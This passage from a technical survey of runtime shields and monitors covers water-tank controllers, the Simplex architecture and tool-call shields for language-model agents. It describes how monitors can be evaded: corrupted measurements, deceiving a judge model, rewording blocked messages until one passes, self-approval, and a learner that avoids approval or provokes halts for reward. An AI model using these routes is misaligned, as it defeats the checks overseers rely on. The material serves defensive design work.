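The circuit trained on rounded labels was the most stable but the least accurate of the three learned monitors. For one rule, none of its verdicts reversed as more inputs went missing, and it returned only "unknown" once all were missing. The circuit trained on exact labels never returned "unknown" for that rule, however many inputs were missing.

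None of the average results reaches the 100% that the proof guarantees, because only 76 to 86% of the gates in the trained circuits belonged to the restricted set that Damera and colleagues wanted to use. Restricting the circuit to those gates from the start reduced its accuracy too much. Even a circuit built only from those gates could make a wrong prediction from complete data, and the guarantee would only keep it from reversing that prediction when data went missing. Because about a third of the verdicts were wrong, I would not let such a monitor approve irreversible actions on its own, though an "unknown" verdict could usefully prompt a person to check.

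### Corrupted measurements

The set-based rule is sound only if the true state is in the set. A shield designed for a gauge error of at most 2 litres will open the inlet at a reading of 91. If the gauge is actually 3 litres too low, the true level is 94 and the tank may overflow. Designing for a larger error restores the guarantee, but the shield then refuses or withholds more harmless commands.

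Engineers can measure the rate of random errors and use it to calculate the remaining risk. Al-Eryani shows that deliberate corruption is different, because an attacker who controls enough of the measurements can make a safe run and an unsafe run look exactly the same to the monitor. Any monitor that relies on those measurements must then either interrupt some safe runs or miss some unsafe ones. More computing power or training data does not help, because the measurements from the two runs are identical.

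A monitor can still preserve safety if it considers every state consistent with the possible corruption. However, an attacker who brings the system close to its limits can force the shield to switch to the fallback, which reduces availability. Authentication helps only partly, because it establishes who sent a measurement but not whether the measurement is true. A stronger defence is to include enough independent measurements that outsiders cannot influence. These only need to show which side of the safety limit the system is on, which can take fewer sensors than reconstructing its whole state.

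### When the wording of the rule is unclear

A verdict can remain unresolved even with perfect sensors if the rule is ambiguous. The tank must hold "between 1 and 99 litres", which so far has been read as including both limits. If the engineer who wrote the rule meant to exclude them, the highest permitted level is 98 litres, and opening the inlet is safe only at 92 litres or below. At a true level of exactly 93 litres, opening the inlet is therefore safe only if the limits are included. The engineer can resolve the verdict by stating which reading was intended.

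The approval rule is less clear because it does not specify whether a deputy counts as a manager, whether an automatic out-of-office reply counts as a message, or whether approval of a draft still applies after the assistant has changed a price in it. Two people could read a complete log showing who approved the draft and what changed, and still disagree about whether the rule permits the message. This suggests that when a verdict is unresolved, the rule needs rewriting if people would still disagree after seeing the full record, and the shield needs more data if they would agree.

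Until somebody rewrites an ambiguous rule, a shield can treat the rule's possible meanings like possible states and allow an action only if every meaning permits it. The designer has to list those meanings in advance, which is feasible for a numerical limit but much harder for a word such as "confidential". Some later shields for language-model agents leave such cases to another language model, which supplies an interpretation but has no authority to decide what the rule's author meant.

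## The withholding monitor and the reinforcement-learning shield compared

When a verdict is unresolved, a withholding monitor holds the output back and waits for the verdict to change. A reinforcement-learning shield has to let some action through in the same step, so it looks for one that is safe in every case it cannot rule out. Waiting works for the office assistant, whose messages can be delayed without harm, but it fails in the water tank.

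| | Withholding monitor | Reinforcement-learning shield |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs to know | The rule and a reliable record of events | The rule, the possible current states, and everything the environment might do next |
| When it acts | When the trace does not yet justify the output | Before any step that could make a violation unavoidable |
| What it does when unresolved | Holds the output while the environment carries on | Picks or permits an action that is safe in every possible case |
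| What it guarantees | No output takes effect before the rule permits it | The run never breaks the rule, if the model is right |
| How it affects the learner | Its actions take effect late or never | A different action takes effect, and the learner sees the result |

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, attribute the difference to what each design takes into account. Most enforcement tools for ordinary software read only the trace and intervene only when it would start to break the rule. This may be too late for a learned system in the physical world, where the enforcer also cannot halt the environment while analysing an action.

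### Opening the inlet at 96 litres

Suppose the tank's gauge is exact, the level is 96 litres, and the controller proposes to open the inlet. A monitor that checks only the current level releases the command because the level is between 1 and 99. If the inlet then adds 2 litres per second and the drain removes nothing, the level is 98 after one second and 100 after two. The monitor returns "violated" and halts the controller, but the inlet must stay open for another second, so the level reaches 102. The tank then keeps filling unless something else closes the inlet, because the controller's last command remains in force.

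With the random flows that Waga and colleagues use, opening the inlet at 96 litres leads to an overflow with probability 22/64, or about 34%.

Checking the level one second ahead doesn't help, because 98 litres is still in range. The monitor would have to look two seconds ahead and account for the three-second rule, which requires much the same model as the shield's. The shield blocks the inlet from opening above 93 litres. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that obey the rule now from states in which a controller can keep obeying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

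### Leaving the inlet closed at a reading of 3

Suppose the gauge can be wrong by up to 2 litres and reads 3, with the inlet closed and free to open. The true level is between 1 and 5. If it is 1, the drain may empty the tank within a second. A monitor that tests whether the level is certain to stay in range for the next second gets an inconclusive result, so it withholds the controller's next command. If that command is "open", the monitor blocks the only action certain to be safe. An open inlet adds at least as much as the drain removes, and three seconds at full flow bring the level to 11 litres at most.

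A designer could make the monitor release "open" by having it evaluate the tank with the proposed command added. But the monitor cannot help if the controller proposes to leave the inlet closed, because withholding that command also leaves the inlet closed. The tank needs a shield that can supply its own action. The reinforcement-learning shield replaces "leave it closed" with "open it", the only choice that is safe at every level from 1 to 5.

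The shield avoids both failures only if its model is right. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres each second, opening the inlet at 93 litres can take the level to 102. If the drain can remove 2 litres each second, a tank at 1 litre may run dry even with the inlet open. A monitor of the current level is worth running beside the shield because it doesn't depend on these flow rates and would at least detect the violation.

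### When withholding and halting are safe

Withholding an output is safe only if the system can stay within the rule, under whatever command is already in force, for as long as the output may have to wait. This depends on the system's current state as well as on the system itself. For example, a closed inlet is harmless for a while when the tank is full, but not when it is nearly empty.

Halting is safe only if the system can reach a state where it can remain without the controller. Hobbs and colleagues give several examples. Ground vehicles and vertical-takeoff aircraft can come to rest in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it can circle indefinitely instead, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A slight push can move the system out of some of these states, so it helps if the fallback also steers it back.

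The tank has no resting state, because in the worst case a closed inlet lets it run dry and an open one lets it overflow. Like the fixed-wing aircraft, it still needs control after the learned controller has stopped. A thermostat-like rule is enough. It opens the inlet at 10 litres or below, closes it at 90 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone, always respecting the three-second rule. With exact readings, this keeps the level in range from every state in the winning region. Halting the learned controller is therefore safe if this rule takes over before the tank leaves that region.

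### Handing control to a trusted fallback

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1990s. A primary controller that nobody has fully verified runs the system while a monitor checks for imminent violations. If the monitor detects one, a switch hands control to a simpler backup controller. "Run time assurance" is the broader term for mechanisms that filter an unverified controller's commands, and Hobbs and colleagues include reinforcement-learning shields among them.

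One version of the switch tests each command by simulation:

1. Work out the state to which the proposed command would lead.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state.
3. Pass the command if the simulated run obeys the rule throughout and ends in a state from which the backup controller is provably safe.
4. Otherwise, apply the backup controller's command now.

In the tank example, the simulation has to cover every possible flow. If the learned controller proposes to open the inlet at 96 litres, the level may be 98 a second later, and the thermostat rule cannot close the inlet before the level reaches 100, so the switch rejects the command. At 93 litres, the simulated level rises to 95, 97 and at most 99, and the thermostat rule closes the inlet in time, so the command passes. Every command that passes leaves the backup controller with a safe way to continue.

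A reinforcement-learning shield allows an action if some later choices could keep the system safe. The Simplex switch checks only the choices its backup controller would make, so a poor backup makes it needlessly strict. If the backup were "close the inlet and leave it closed", no command would ever pass, because the drain could eventually empty the tank. But the switch avoids solving a game over all states, which may be impossible for a system with many continuous dimensions. It still needs a model for the simulation, and small errors in the model matter more in longer simulations.

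Hobbs and colleagues add that the backup controller need not be trustworthy if the switch checks each escape plan it proposes. When a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed. Even a neural network could therefore propose the plans.

A designer also has to decide when the learned controller gets control back. In an "unlatched" system, it regains control as soon as the danger condition ends, which can make control switch rapidly back and forth and wear out valves or motors. A "latched" system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed delay or a human operator's decision.

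If commands vary continuously, a filter can adjust them gradually instead of switching. Active set invariance filtering picks the command closest to the proposed one among those that don't reduce the safety margin too quickly. For example, suppose a car at distance d from a wall and speed v can brake or accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. Its margin is h = 2d − v², which is zero when full braking would just stop it in time. If the designer requires that h fall by no more than h per second, the acceleration may be at most h/(2v) − 1. At 4 metres per second, this limit has no effect 20 metres from the wall. At 12 metres the car may no longer accelerate, at 10 it must brake at half strength, and at 8 it must brake fully. A Simplex switch would let the car accelerate for longer and then brake at full strength.

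### Experience with aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor, in another jet, called three times for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had entered service on these jets in the autumn of 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

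Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS as a Simplex design with a human pilot as the primary controller. The system predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and intervenes when that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them with no protection.

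The engineers therefore needed to measure how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or switch the system off.

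Auto GCAS does not intervene when a subsystem that supports it has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. A withholding monitor does the opposite, blocking the primary controller's commands when evidence is missing. Leaving control with the pilot makes sense because a trained pilot is usually the better judge when the instruments fail. It would be much harder to justify leaving control with an unverified neural network that read the same faulty instruments.

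The rescue shows that switching to a fallback can work in service, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it does. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%, which increased test pilots' trust, but that figure is for a system that guards human pilots and may not apply to learned controllers. A pilot rarely flies at the ground by mistake, whereas a learned controller might need the fallback far more often and in situations its designers did not foresee.

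Safety limits can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. One experimental design gives each limit its own monitor and recovery manoeuvre and deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. Engineers can verify and replace these parts separately, but the aircraft may leave its airspace while avoiding the ground. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it costs much more to develop.

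Hobbs and colleagues advise against run time assurance if a simple controller meets the requirements, if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, or if the system is not critical to safety or to its mission. The extra parts cost money, can fail, and give attackers more targets.

### The case for withholding

A withholding monitor does not need a full model of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues point out that if nothing is known about how an environment behaves, no method can guarantee that even the learner's first step is safe. The approval rule avoids this problem because an assistant that sends nothing obeys it, whatever clients and managers do. The designer needs to know only one fact about the environment: that waiting does no harm.

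Withholding also saves the learned system from proposing the same output again. This is an advantage only if the delay is reversible, meaning that the message still achieves its purpose when sent late. A message to cancel an order before a 9:10 deadline fails if it is sent after 9:10, so it needs an expiry time and a fallback, such as a phone call to the manager at 9:05.

Some shields for reinforcement learning also make the agent wait. In 2021, Könighofer and co-workers proposed an "online" shield that uses the time between two decisions to analyse only the next few steps, instead of analysing every state in advance. The analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so the method suits agents that don't have to act at every step and can wait for the shield without causing harm. The same condition applies to withholding.

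A designer who wants some foresight without computing a winning region can check predictions. In *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, Ulus (2026) proposes rules with two parts, a condition on the past and a requirement for the future. At each moment, the autonomous system supplies several predicted runs. If the record so far meets a rule's condition, the monitor rejects every predicted run that breaks that rule's requirement, and the system chooses its next action from the remaining runs.

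The quality of this filter depends on the predictions. At 96 litres, the monitor would accept a prediction based on average flows, in which the level rises to 97, 98 and 99 after the inlet opens, despite the 34% risk of an overflow. It would reject a worst-case prediction of 98 and then 100. All the predicted runs may also fail. The past-time monitors that the design reuses take tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation, but Ulus warns of a substantial load when a system generates thousands of predictions with hundreds of states each. At 100 nanoseconds per state, checking a thousand predictions of 300 states against one rule would take 30 milliseconds. Ulus describes the architecture but reports no safety tests.

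### The cost to learning

When the shield replaces an action, learning becomes more complicated, but the agent still observes what the replacement does and can credit the reward to it. A withheld action may produce no result for a long time. Suppose the office assistant is still learning and receives a reward when a client replies. If its message is held from 9:00 to 9:20, the assistant will have taken many other actions by the time the reply arrives, and a simple learning algorithm may credit the reward to one of those. To prevent this, the shield would have to label the reward with the proposed action that earned it.

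Delay also makes a good action look worse. Learning algorithms usually multiply a future reward by a discount factor γ for each step before it arrives. If the assistant takes one step per minute and γ is 0.95, a reward of 1 delayed by 20 minutes counts as 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The assistant would then prefer a message that needs no approval and earns 0.4 at once. It would learn to avoid the approval process even though the manager would have approved the better message.

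The proofs that shielded learning converges require the shield's corrections to stay fixed over time. For a queue, the assistant would have to observe which messages are waiting, and the chance of approval in a given situation would have to stay constant. A manager who gradually becomes stricter breaks the second condition.

In the tank, withholding "open" amounts to replacing it with "leave it closed", so the agent can learn from the result as it would under a shield. But the replacement is always the same, even when it is bad for the task, whereas a replacing shield can choose among the safe actions.

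Halting can reward the wrong behaviour. In the drone demonstrations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives a small penalty for every step, which encourages quick deliveries. Suppose a delivery takes 30 steps at a penalty of 1 each and earns 20 at the end, for a total of −10. If a violation halts the run after one step without a further penalty, the agent scores −1 and learns to provoke the halt. The designer has to penalise halting enough that it scores lower than finishing the task.

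These training drawbacks follow from how reinforcement learning assigns credit, and measuring their size in practice would require experiments. Hobbs and colleagues consider how best to include run time assurance in training an open research question, even for systems that replace actions. An operator who buys a model that no longer learns avoids these drawbacks, and withholding then leads only to delays and missed opportunities.

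## Three-way decisions on the tool calls of language-model agents, from 2025

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that send e-mail, change a booking or run a command. Many calls can wait a few minutes without harm, so a shield can often withhold them. Progent, a system from 2025, checks each call against rules about tool names and arguments. When a shield's rules neither clearly permit nor clearly forbid a call, some shields hold it for a person, while others send it to a second model, or refuse it and let the agent try again.

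### From a proposed call to a decision

The model writes a call as text, with the name of a tool and its arguments, and a separate program called the executor carries it out. The shield sits between the two. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a shield that handles each call in four steps:

1. It rewrites the call in a standard form. In Fatmi's example, three versions of the same e-mail call differ in the order of their fields, a stray space and an empty extra field. All three reduce to the same text and so to the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from that text.
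2. It evaluates the standard form against the current version of the policy and a snapshot of the system's state. The result is to permit, defer or deny the call.
3. It writes the decision to a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so that a later change to the log is detectable.
4. If the decision is to permit, it issues a signed permission for that hash. The executor rejects any call that arrives without one.

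The executor requires a permission, so an agent that reaches the tool by another route still cannot use it. The permission expires, and it specifies the policy version and the state snapshot, so the agent cannot reuse it for a different call or after the policy has changed. The standard form removes only differences of format. Fatmi excludes the interpretation of content, so two e-mails containing the same promise in different words count as two different actions.

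The second step depends on facts, such as whether a manager has approved. The shield in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the office assistant writes that the manager has approved, the shield does not accept this as a fact, whether the assistant invented the approval or copied it from an attacker's e-mail. Kekatos and colleagues record who caused each event and count an approval only if it came from someone other than the agent. Without this condition, an agent with access to the approval tool could approve its own request.

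In NOMOS, a confirmation covers a single attempt. If a booking change fails and the agent tries again, the user has to confirm the new attempt, because it may differ from the one they agreed to. The office assistant's approval rule is looser, since one approval covers the rest of the run.

### What happens to an undecided call

Faramesh most resembles the withholding monitor. If its policy requires approval for messages to clients and the assistant proposes one, Faramesh defers the call, which stays pending until a person decides. If the assistant proposes the same message again in the meantime, the second call waits for the same approval, and the executor sends the message only once. This mechanism could also suppress a legitimate repeat, such as a second payment of the same amount to one supplier, unless an invoice number or some other detail distinguishes the two.

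A call can also become outdated while it waits. In Fatmi's example, the decision on a deferred e-mail becomes a denial after the system's state changes. Tying permissions to a snapshot of that state prevents the executor from acting on an old approval. But if the snapshot covers too much, an irrelevant change, such as the arrival of another e-mail, will invalidate approvals that are still good. Faramesh denies or defers a call when the policy is missing or the shield fails.

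*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves undecided cases to a language model. It checks commands that an agent is about to run through a shell, the program that accepts typed instructions to a computer. It gives each command four scores between 0 and 1, for its structure, what it does, which files it touches and how closely it resembles known attacks. The risk score is a weighted sum of these four. The verdict is ALLOW if the risk score is below a lower threshold, DENY if it is at or above an upper threshold, and WARN if it is in between.

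A WARN becomes a denial at once if the command matches a publicly catalogued attack with high confidence, writes to a protected location, touches a file that holds secrets, or scores high within a class of dangerous commands. Otherwise, a language model receives the command and the evidence and returns ALLOW or DENY, and it must deny when uncertain.

CARE evaluates each command in isolation, without access to the user's request or the conversation, so waiting for a later approval could not change the result. WARN is therefore only an intermediate step, and the agent always receives a yes or a no.

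CARE can also run without the language model, in which case it blocks every WARN. Adding the model can therefore only release commands that CARE would otherwise block. The model can correct false alarms, but it is never given a dangerous command that scored below the lower threshold, and an attacker who deceives it gets a suspicious command through. *Bounded Loops* combines a fixed check and a model in the opposite way, accepting work only if both accept it. The paper proves that adding the model then cannot let through more bad work, however poor the model is, although it may reject more good work. An attacker who deceives the model still has to get past the fixed check. A designer who fears misses more than false alarms should prefer this arrangement.

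The gates in *Bounded Loops* check finished work instead of single calls, and their third verdict, INCAPACITY, means that the check could not be carried out. Suppose an agent has to deliver a data file, which a gate compares with a reference file. The gate gets the same error if either file is unreadable. The agent is responsible for the data file, so if that file is unreadable, the verdict is REJECT and the agent tries again. An unreadable reference file leads to INCAPACITY and ends the run, because the agent may not change that file and so cannot fix it by trying again. The gate distinguishes the two cases using a list of files that the agent may not change. The designer writes this list before the run.

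An empty result never counts as INCAPACITY, but a gate can still pass it. For example, a gate that searches a legal memo for invented citations finds none in an empty memo and returns PASS. The designer has to separately require that the memo exists and contains citations.

All these designs fix in advance what follows from each verdict. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes these consequences with experience. A trained model called the guard labels events in a run as safe or unsafe, and a separate Guard Policy determines how the system interprets and enforces these labels. The system revises the policy after each task and applies the new version from the next task on. It can therefore drop a response that keeps blocking harmless work, but its protection depends on what the policy contains at the time. For instance, if the policy let the agent continue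 after checking its own action, the agent would judge its own proposal, which NOMOS and *Bounded Loops* both rule out.

| Design | When a case is undecided | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Fatmi | The policy requires approval | The call waits for a person |
| Liu and colleagues | The risk score lies between two thresholds | A language model decides at once |
| *Bounded Loops* | The check could not take place | The run stops with an error |
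| Kekatos and colleagues | A fallible component suspects a violation | An operator decides, or the shield refuses |
| Yu and colleagues | A fact is missing | The shield blocks or allows the call, depending on the type of rule |

### How wording decides the default

NOMOS can only ALLOW or BLOCK a call, so when a fact is missing, the form of the rule determines which it does. A FORBIDDEN rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a PRECONDITION rule blocks a call until its condition holds.

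An airline's policy says that passengers cannot modify basic economy flights. NOMOS turns this into a FORBIDDEN rule on the tool that changes flights, with the condition "the cabin is basic economy". A designer could also write it as a PRECONDITION rule, under which the agent may change a flight only if the cabin is not basic economy. The two versions agree whenever the shield knows the cabin:

| Recorded cabin | "Forbidden if basic economy" | "Allowed only if not basic economy" |
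|---|---|---|
| Basic economy | Block | Block |
| Standard economy | Allow | Allow |
| No record | Allow | Block |

If the agent tries to change a booking it never looked up, the first version lets the call through without any sign that something is missing. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation. A shield with a third verdict could avoid both defaults by withholding the call until the agent looks up the booking.

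Kekatos and colleagues use a convention with similar effects, counting a condition as false if it concerns an object with no recorded location or an obligation that never began. A rule that requires a clearance before launch therefore blocks the launch when the clearance is missing, but a rule that forbids a record from being outside its permitted servers allows a record with no known location.

A FORBIDDEN rule can also fail because it depends on an argument that the tool doesn't have. One condition in NOMOS, "the recipient is unknown", reads only an argument called "recipient", so a rule with this condition would never block calls to a tool that uses another name for its target. In a version of NOMOS for a second benchmark, a check before deployment finds such rules and replaces the condition with a broader one, "the user did not name the target". The broader condition doesn't exempt recipients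 from earlier transactions, so it blocks some legitimate calls that the original was meant to allow.

### Checking the rules before they run

A shield that applies its rules mechanically will also apply badly written ones. NOMOS uses a language model to extract its rules from a written policy. One retail policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two look-up tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past it.

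To reduce such errors, NOMOS lets the language model write only "block when" followed by a condition from a fixed list. An ordinary program then works out whether this makes a FORBIDDEN or a PRECONDITION rule. In earlier trials without this restriction, the model wrote some rules backwards, so that they blocked the permitted case. NOMOS also has the model read the policy five times and keeps only the rules that a majority of the readings produce.

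Before this vote, a program checks every proposed rule. For each condition, it has a list of the tools that can satisfy or clear the condition and a list of the arguments that the condition reads. With these it can find several kinds of defect:

- If a rule blocks a tool that is needed to lift the block, the program removes that tool from the rule.
- If a rule demands confirmation for a tool that only reads data, the program limits the rule to tools that change something.
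- If a tool lacks the argument that the condition reads, the program removes the tool from the rule.
- If a condition depends on particular tools to lift the block and the system has none of them, the program rejects the rule.

In the retail example, the program removes the two look-up tools from the rule, which still blocks the others until the agent has authenticated the user. Such defects affected 29 of the 79 rules the model proposed for an airline and 7 of the 53 it proposed for a retailer.

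The checks treat each rule separately, so they can miss a deadlock in which two rules each block the tool needed to lift the other. They also can't establish that a rule matches the policy's meaning. The model turned a clause about checking for overdue bills before requesting payment into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when a company sends them.

To catch errors of this kind, NOMOS replays its rules over recorded conversations in which the agent ran without a shield, and counts how often each rule would have refused a call in a successful run. The rule about overdue bills would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The replay can only flag suspicious rules, because it does not show what the agent would have done after a refusal, and a successful run may still contain a call that the policy forbids.

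Other systems use heavier methods. VeriGuard, for example, generates code for each policy and uses a verification tool to prove that the code meets a formal contract. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a stronger guarantee than theirs, but someone has to provide a formal contract for every policy. The proof also doesn't show that the contract captures what the policy's author meant.

### Combining several verdicts

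A harmful result may need several calls, each of them harmless by itself. Kekatos and colleagues argue that a shield which inspects one call at a time must miss such cases. Their shield keeps a record of the run and checks three aspects of each call: where things are or could go, the order and timing of events, and the content of texts. Each check returns one of four verdicts, in order of seriousness:

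satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated

The combined verdict is the most serious of the three in this order. For example, if the checks return "satisfied", "presumably violated" and "presumably satisfied", the result is "presumably violated". A single definite violation makes the result a definite violation, and the result is "satisfied" only if all three checks return "satisfied". As before, "presumably" marks the judgement of a fallible component.

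CARE's weighted sum, unlike the maximum, can dilute a warning. With four equal weights, a command that scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the others has a total of only 0.25, which may be below the lower threshold. The maximum doesn't add warnings up, however, so three separate suspicions have the same effect as one. There is no sound basis for adding them without probabilities attached to them.

The maximum alone cannot handle rules that apply only in certain circumstances. In one scenario, an aircraft with a protective medical marking crosses the front line with ammunition aboard. The crossing, the cargo and the marking are each lawful, but combining them misuses the marking. If the location check returned "violated" for every crossing, the shield would also refuse lawful flights.

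Kekatos and colleagues therefore let a rule have guards, conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply. If any guard is false, the verdict on the rule is "satisfied". If all are true, the verdict is the maximum over the checks that the rule uses. In the scenario, the guard is that the aircraft is beyond the front line. The checks establish from the record that the aircraft still displays the marking, and from the text of the cargo list that it carries ammunition. The shield then takes the maximum over all the rules that apply.

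Adding a guard to a rule can never cause a new refusal, because a false guard makes the verdict "satisfied" and a true guard leaves it unchanged. But a guard can remove a refusal that was needed. Guards are either true or false, and a condition about an object with no recorded location counts as false. An aircraft whose position is missing from the record would therefore count as not having crossed the line, and the rule would not apply to it.

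The check on location can also stop a run before any data has reached a forbidden place. It uses a map of servers and the links between them, where a link within one permitted group has length 0 and a link across a boundary has length 1. Suppose the agent asks to open a data feed from a hospital's server to a partner's server that may not hold patient records. The shield refuses because the feed would create a path from a record to a forbidden server. Once the feed was open, a record might travel along it without another tool call that the shield could refuse.

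One reason to keep the check on location separate is that the temporal logic Kekatos and colleagues use for order and timing cannot express "some path exists" for networks of every size. An engineer could list all the paths in the rule for a small, known network, but the list would be out of date as soon as the agent opened a new link.

### One call under two blocking policies

In an example modelled on one of Kekatos and colleagues' test cases, an agent asks to send a report to an allied hospital. The hospital may receive casualty records if somebody has authorised their release. The report has no classification marking, but its text contains phrases typical of casualty records, and the log contains no authorisation.

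The shield first applies the call to a copy of its world model, which then places the report at the hospital. It checks the text next because the other checks depend on the type of document. A phrase match suggests that the report is a casualty record. The text check finds nothing else wrong, so it returns "presumably satisfied". The hospital is a permitted destination, so the location check returns "satisfied". The check on order and timing finds no authorisation. This would be a definite violation if the report were marked as a casualty record, but the phrase match only suggests that it is one, so the verdict is "presumably violated".

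The maximum of the three is "presumably violated". The shield undoes the change to its copy, and its blocking set, the list of verdicts on which it refuses a call, determines what happens next. The first row of the table is this call, and each of the others changes one fact:

| Report and log | Combined verdict | Set contains only "violated" | Set also contains "presumably violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
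| No marking, no authorisation | Presumably violated | Ask an operator | Refuse |
| Marked as a casualty record, no authorisation | Violated | Refuse | Refuse |
| No marking, authorisation on record | Presumably satisfied | Carry out | Carry out |

The two settings differ only in the first row, where the operator can read the report and check whether it concerns a casualty. The stricter setting needs no operator, but it refuses harmless reports that contain the listed phrases. In every refusal, the shield lists the rule and the checks behind the verdict, so the agent or a person can see that an authorisation is missing.

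### Missed violations and false blocks

A gate has to rely on a fallible judge to enforce Ray's rule against e-mailing personal information to recipients outside an approved list. The judge scores how likely each message is to contain personal information, and the gate blocks messages with high scores. The gate's miss rate is the share of forbidden messages it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted messages it blocks.

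Suppose all the messages go to recipients outside the list, and the judge has three possible scores:

| Score | Share of forbidden messages | Share of permitted messages |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 2% |
| Medium | 20% | 18% |
| Low | 10% | 80% |

Out of 1,000 messages, let 10 be forbidden. The designer can choose among the following rules, or mix them by chance:

| The gate blocks | Miss rate | False-block rate | Forbidden messages sent | Permitted messages blocked |
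|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 30% | 2% | 3 | 20 |
| High scores and a random half of medium ones | 20% | 11% | 2 | 109 |
| High and medium scores | 10% | 20% | 1 | 198 |
| Everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 990 |

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to show that no other rule based on the same scores can do better. The best rule ranks each score by its frequency among forbidden messages divided by its frequency among permitted ones, and blocks the highest-ranked scores first. This ratio is 35 for a high score, about 1.1 for a medium one and 0.125 for a low one. To miss at most 10% of violations, any gate that relies only on this judge's scores must block at least 20% of permitted messages.

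A third verdict can improve on this limit only by bringing in new information. Suppose the gate blocks messages with high scores, releases those with low scores and holds those with medium scores for a reviewer who always judges correctly. One forbidden message still gets out and 20 permitted ones are blocked, so the false-block rate falls from 20% to 2% at the same miss rate. The reviewer has to read about 180 messages to find 2 violations. If the reviewer starts to approve everything unread, the miss rate rises to 30%, the same as if the gate had released the held messages itself.

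The same reasoning applies to CARE's second judge. If it received only the risk score, it could not improve on a well-chosen threshold. But it also receives the command and the separate pieces of evidence, which may distinguish two commands with the same score.

In practice, a designer has to estimate the error rates from examples. Ray uses conformal calibration, which chooses the threshold from the scores of known violations. With 99 such examples and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the gate can block everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest example. A new violation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it scores lower is at most 5%. With only 9 examples, setting the threshold at the lowest score guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 10%, and the gate would have to block everything to guarantee 5%.

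This guarantee holds on average over the possible sets of examples, and it fails if new violations differ from the old ones. An attacker may rewrite a message so that the judge gives it a low score. If there is a limit on how much the attacker can alter what the judge sees, the designer can add a margin to the threshold, but this causes more false blocks.

### When a refusal changes the next proposal

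The limit on error rates assumes that the gate's decisions don't change the agent's messages. But an agent may respond to a refusal by rewording the message, splitting it in two, asking for approval or giving up. Ray shows that the judge's scores, together with records of the agent running without a gate, may then not be enough to determine the true trade-off.

Suppose two assistants send exactly the same messages when there is no gate. When a gate refuses a forbidden message, the first assistant drops it, while the second rewords it and tries again, up to five attempts in all. If the gate misses 10% of violations and its errors are independent, a forbidden message gets through in 10% of cases with the first assistant and in about 41% with the second (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Records made without a gate contain no refusals, so nobody could use them to tell the two assistants apart.

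A shield can also reduce the harm of a false block by explaining the refusal. NOMOS returns the text of the broken rule with each refusal, so the agent can obtain the missing confirmation and propose the call again, and the user loses one step instead of the whole task.

To find the trade-off in such cases, Ray adds a model of how the agent responds. The model consists of a finite set of situations and the probabilities of moving between them after the gate allows or blocks a proposal. A computer can then search for the policy that blocks the fewest permitted actions while keeping the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe below a limit. The gate can't directly observe whether a proposal is forbidden, so the policy works with probabilities that it updates after every score. The designer needs data from runs with an active gate to learn how the agent reacts to refusals.

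The best response to a score may then depend on what happened earlier in the run. In the example with three scores, 1% of first proposals are forbidden, so a first proposal with a medium score has about a 1.1% chance of being forbidden. If half of all messages proposed straight after a refusal are forbidden, one with a medium score has about a 53% chance. A gate could reasonably release the first message and hold the second, even though both have the same score.

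## What tests of shielded language-model agents found

In 2026 researchers tested several shields for language-model agents in simulations, benchmarks and sandboxes. The shields stopped many of the violations they targeted, and some stopped all of them. Shielding reduced the number of tasks agents completed in most tests, by as much as 29% in one, but in one benchmark a shielded agent completed more tasks than an unshielded one. The remaining failures came mostly from wrong evidence, judges' mistakes and tools that bypassed the check.

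### Attacks that take several steps

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks on an agent that plans medical evacuations, and nine harmless runs for comparison. Most of the attacks consist of calls that look acceptable one at a time. In one, the agent opens a data feed to a partner, and a casualty record can then escape through it. Their shield combines checks on location, on order and timing, and on the content of texts. They compared it with partial versions and with a simple check that judges each call by itself:

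| Shield | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
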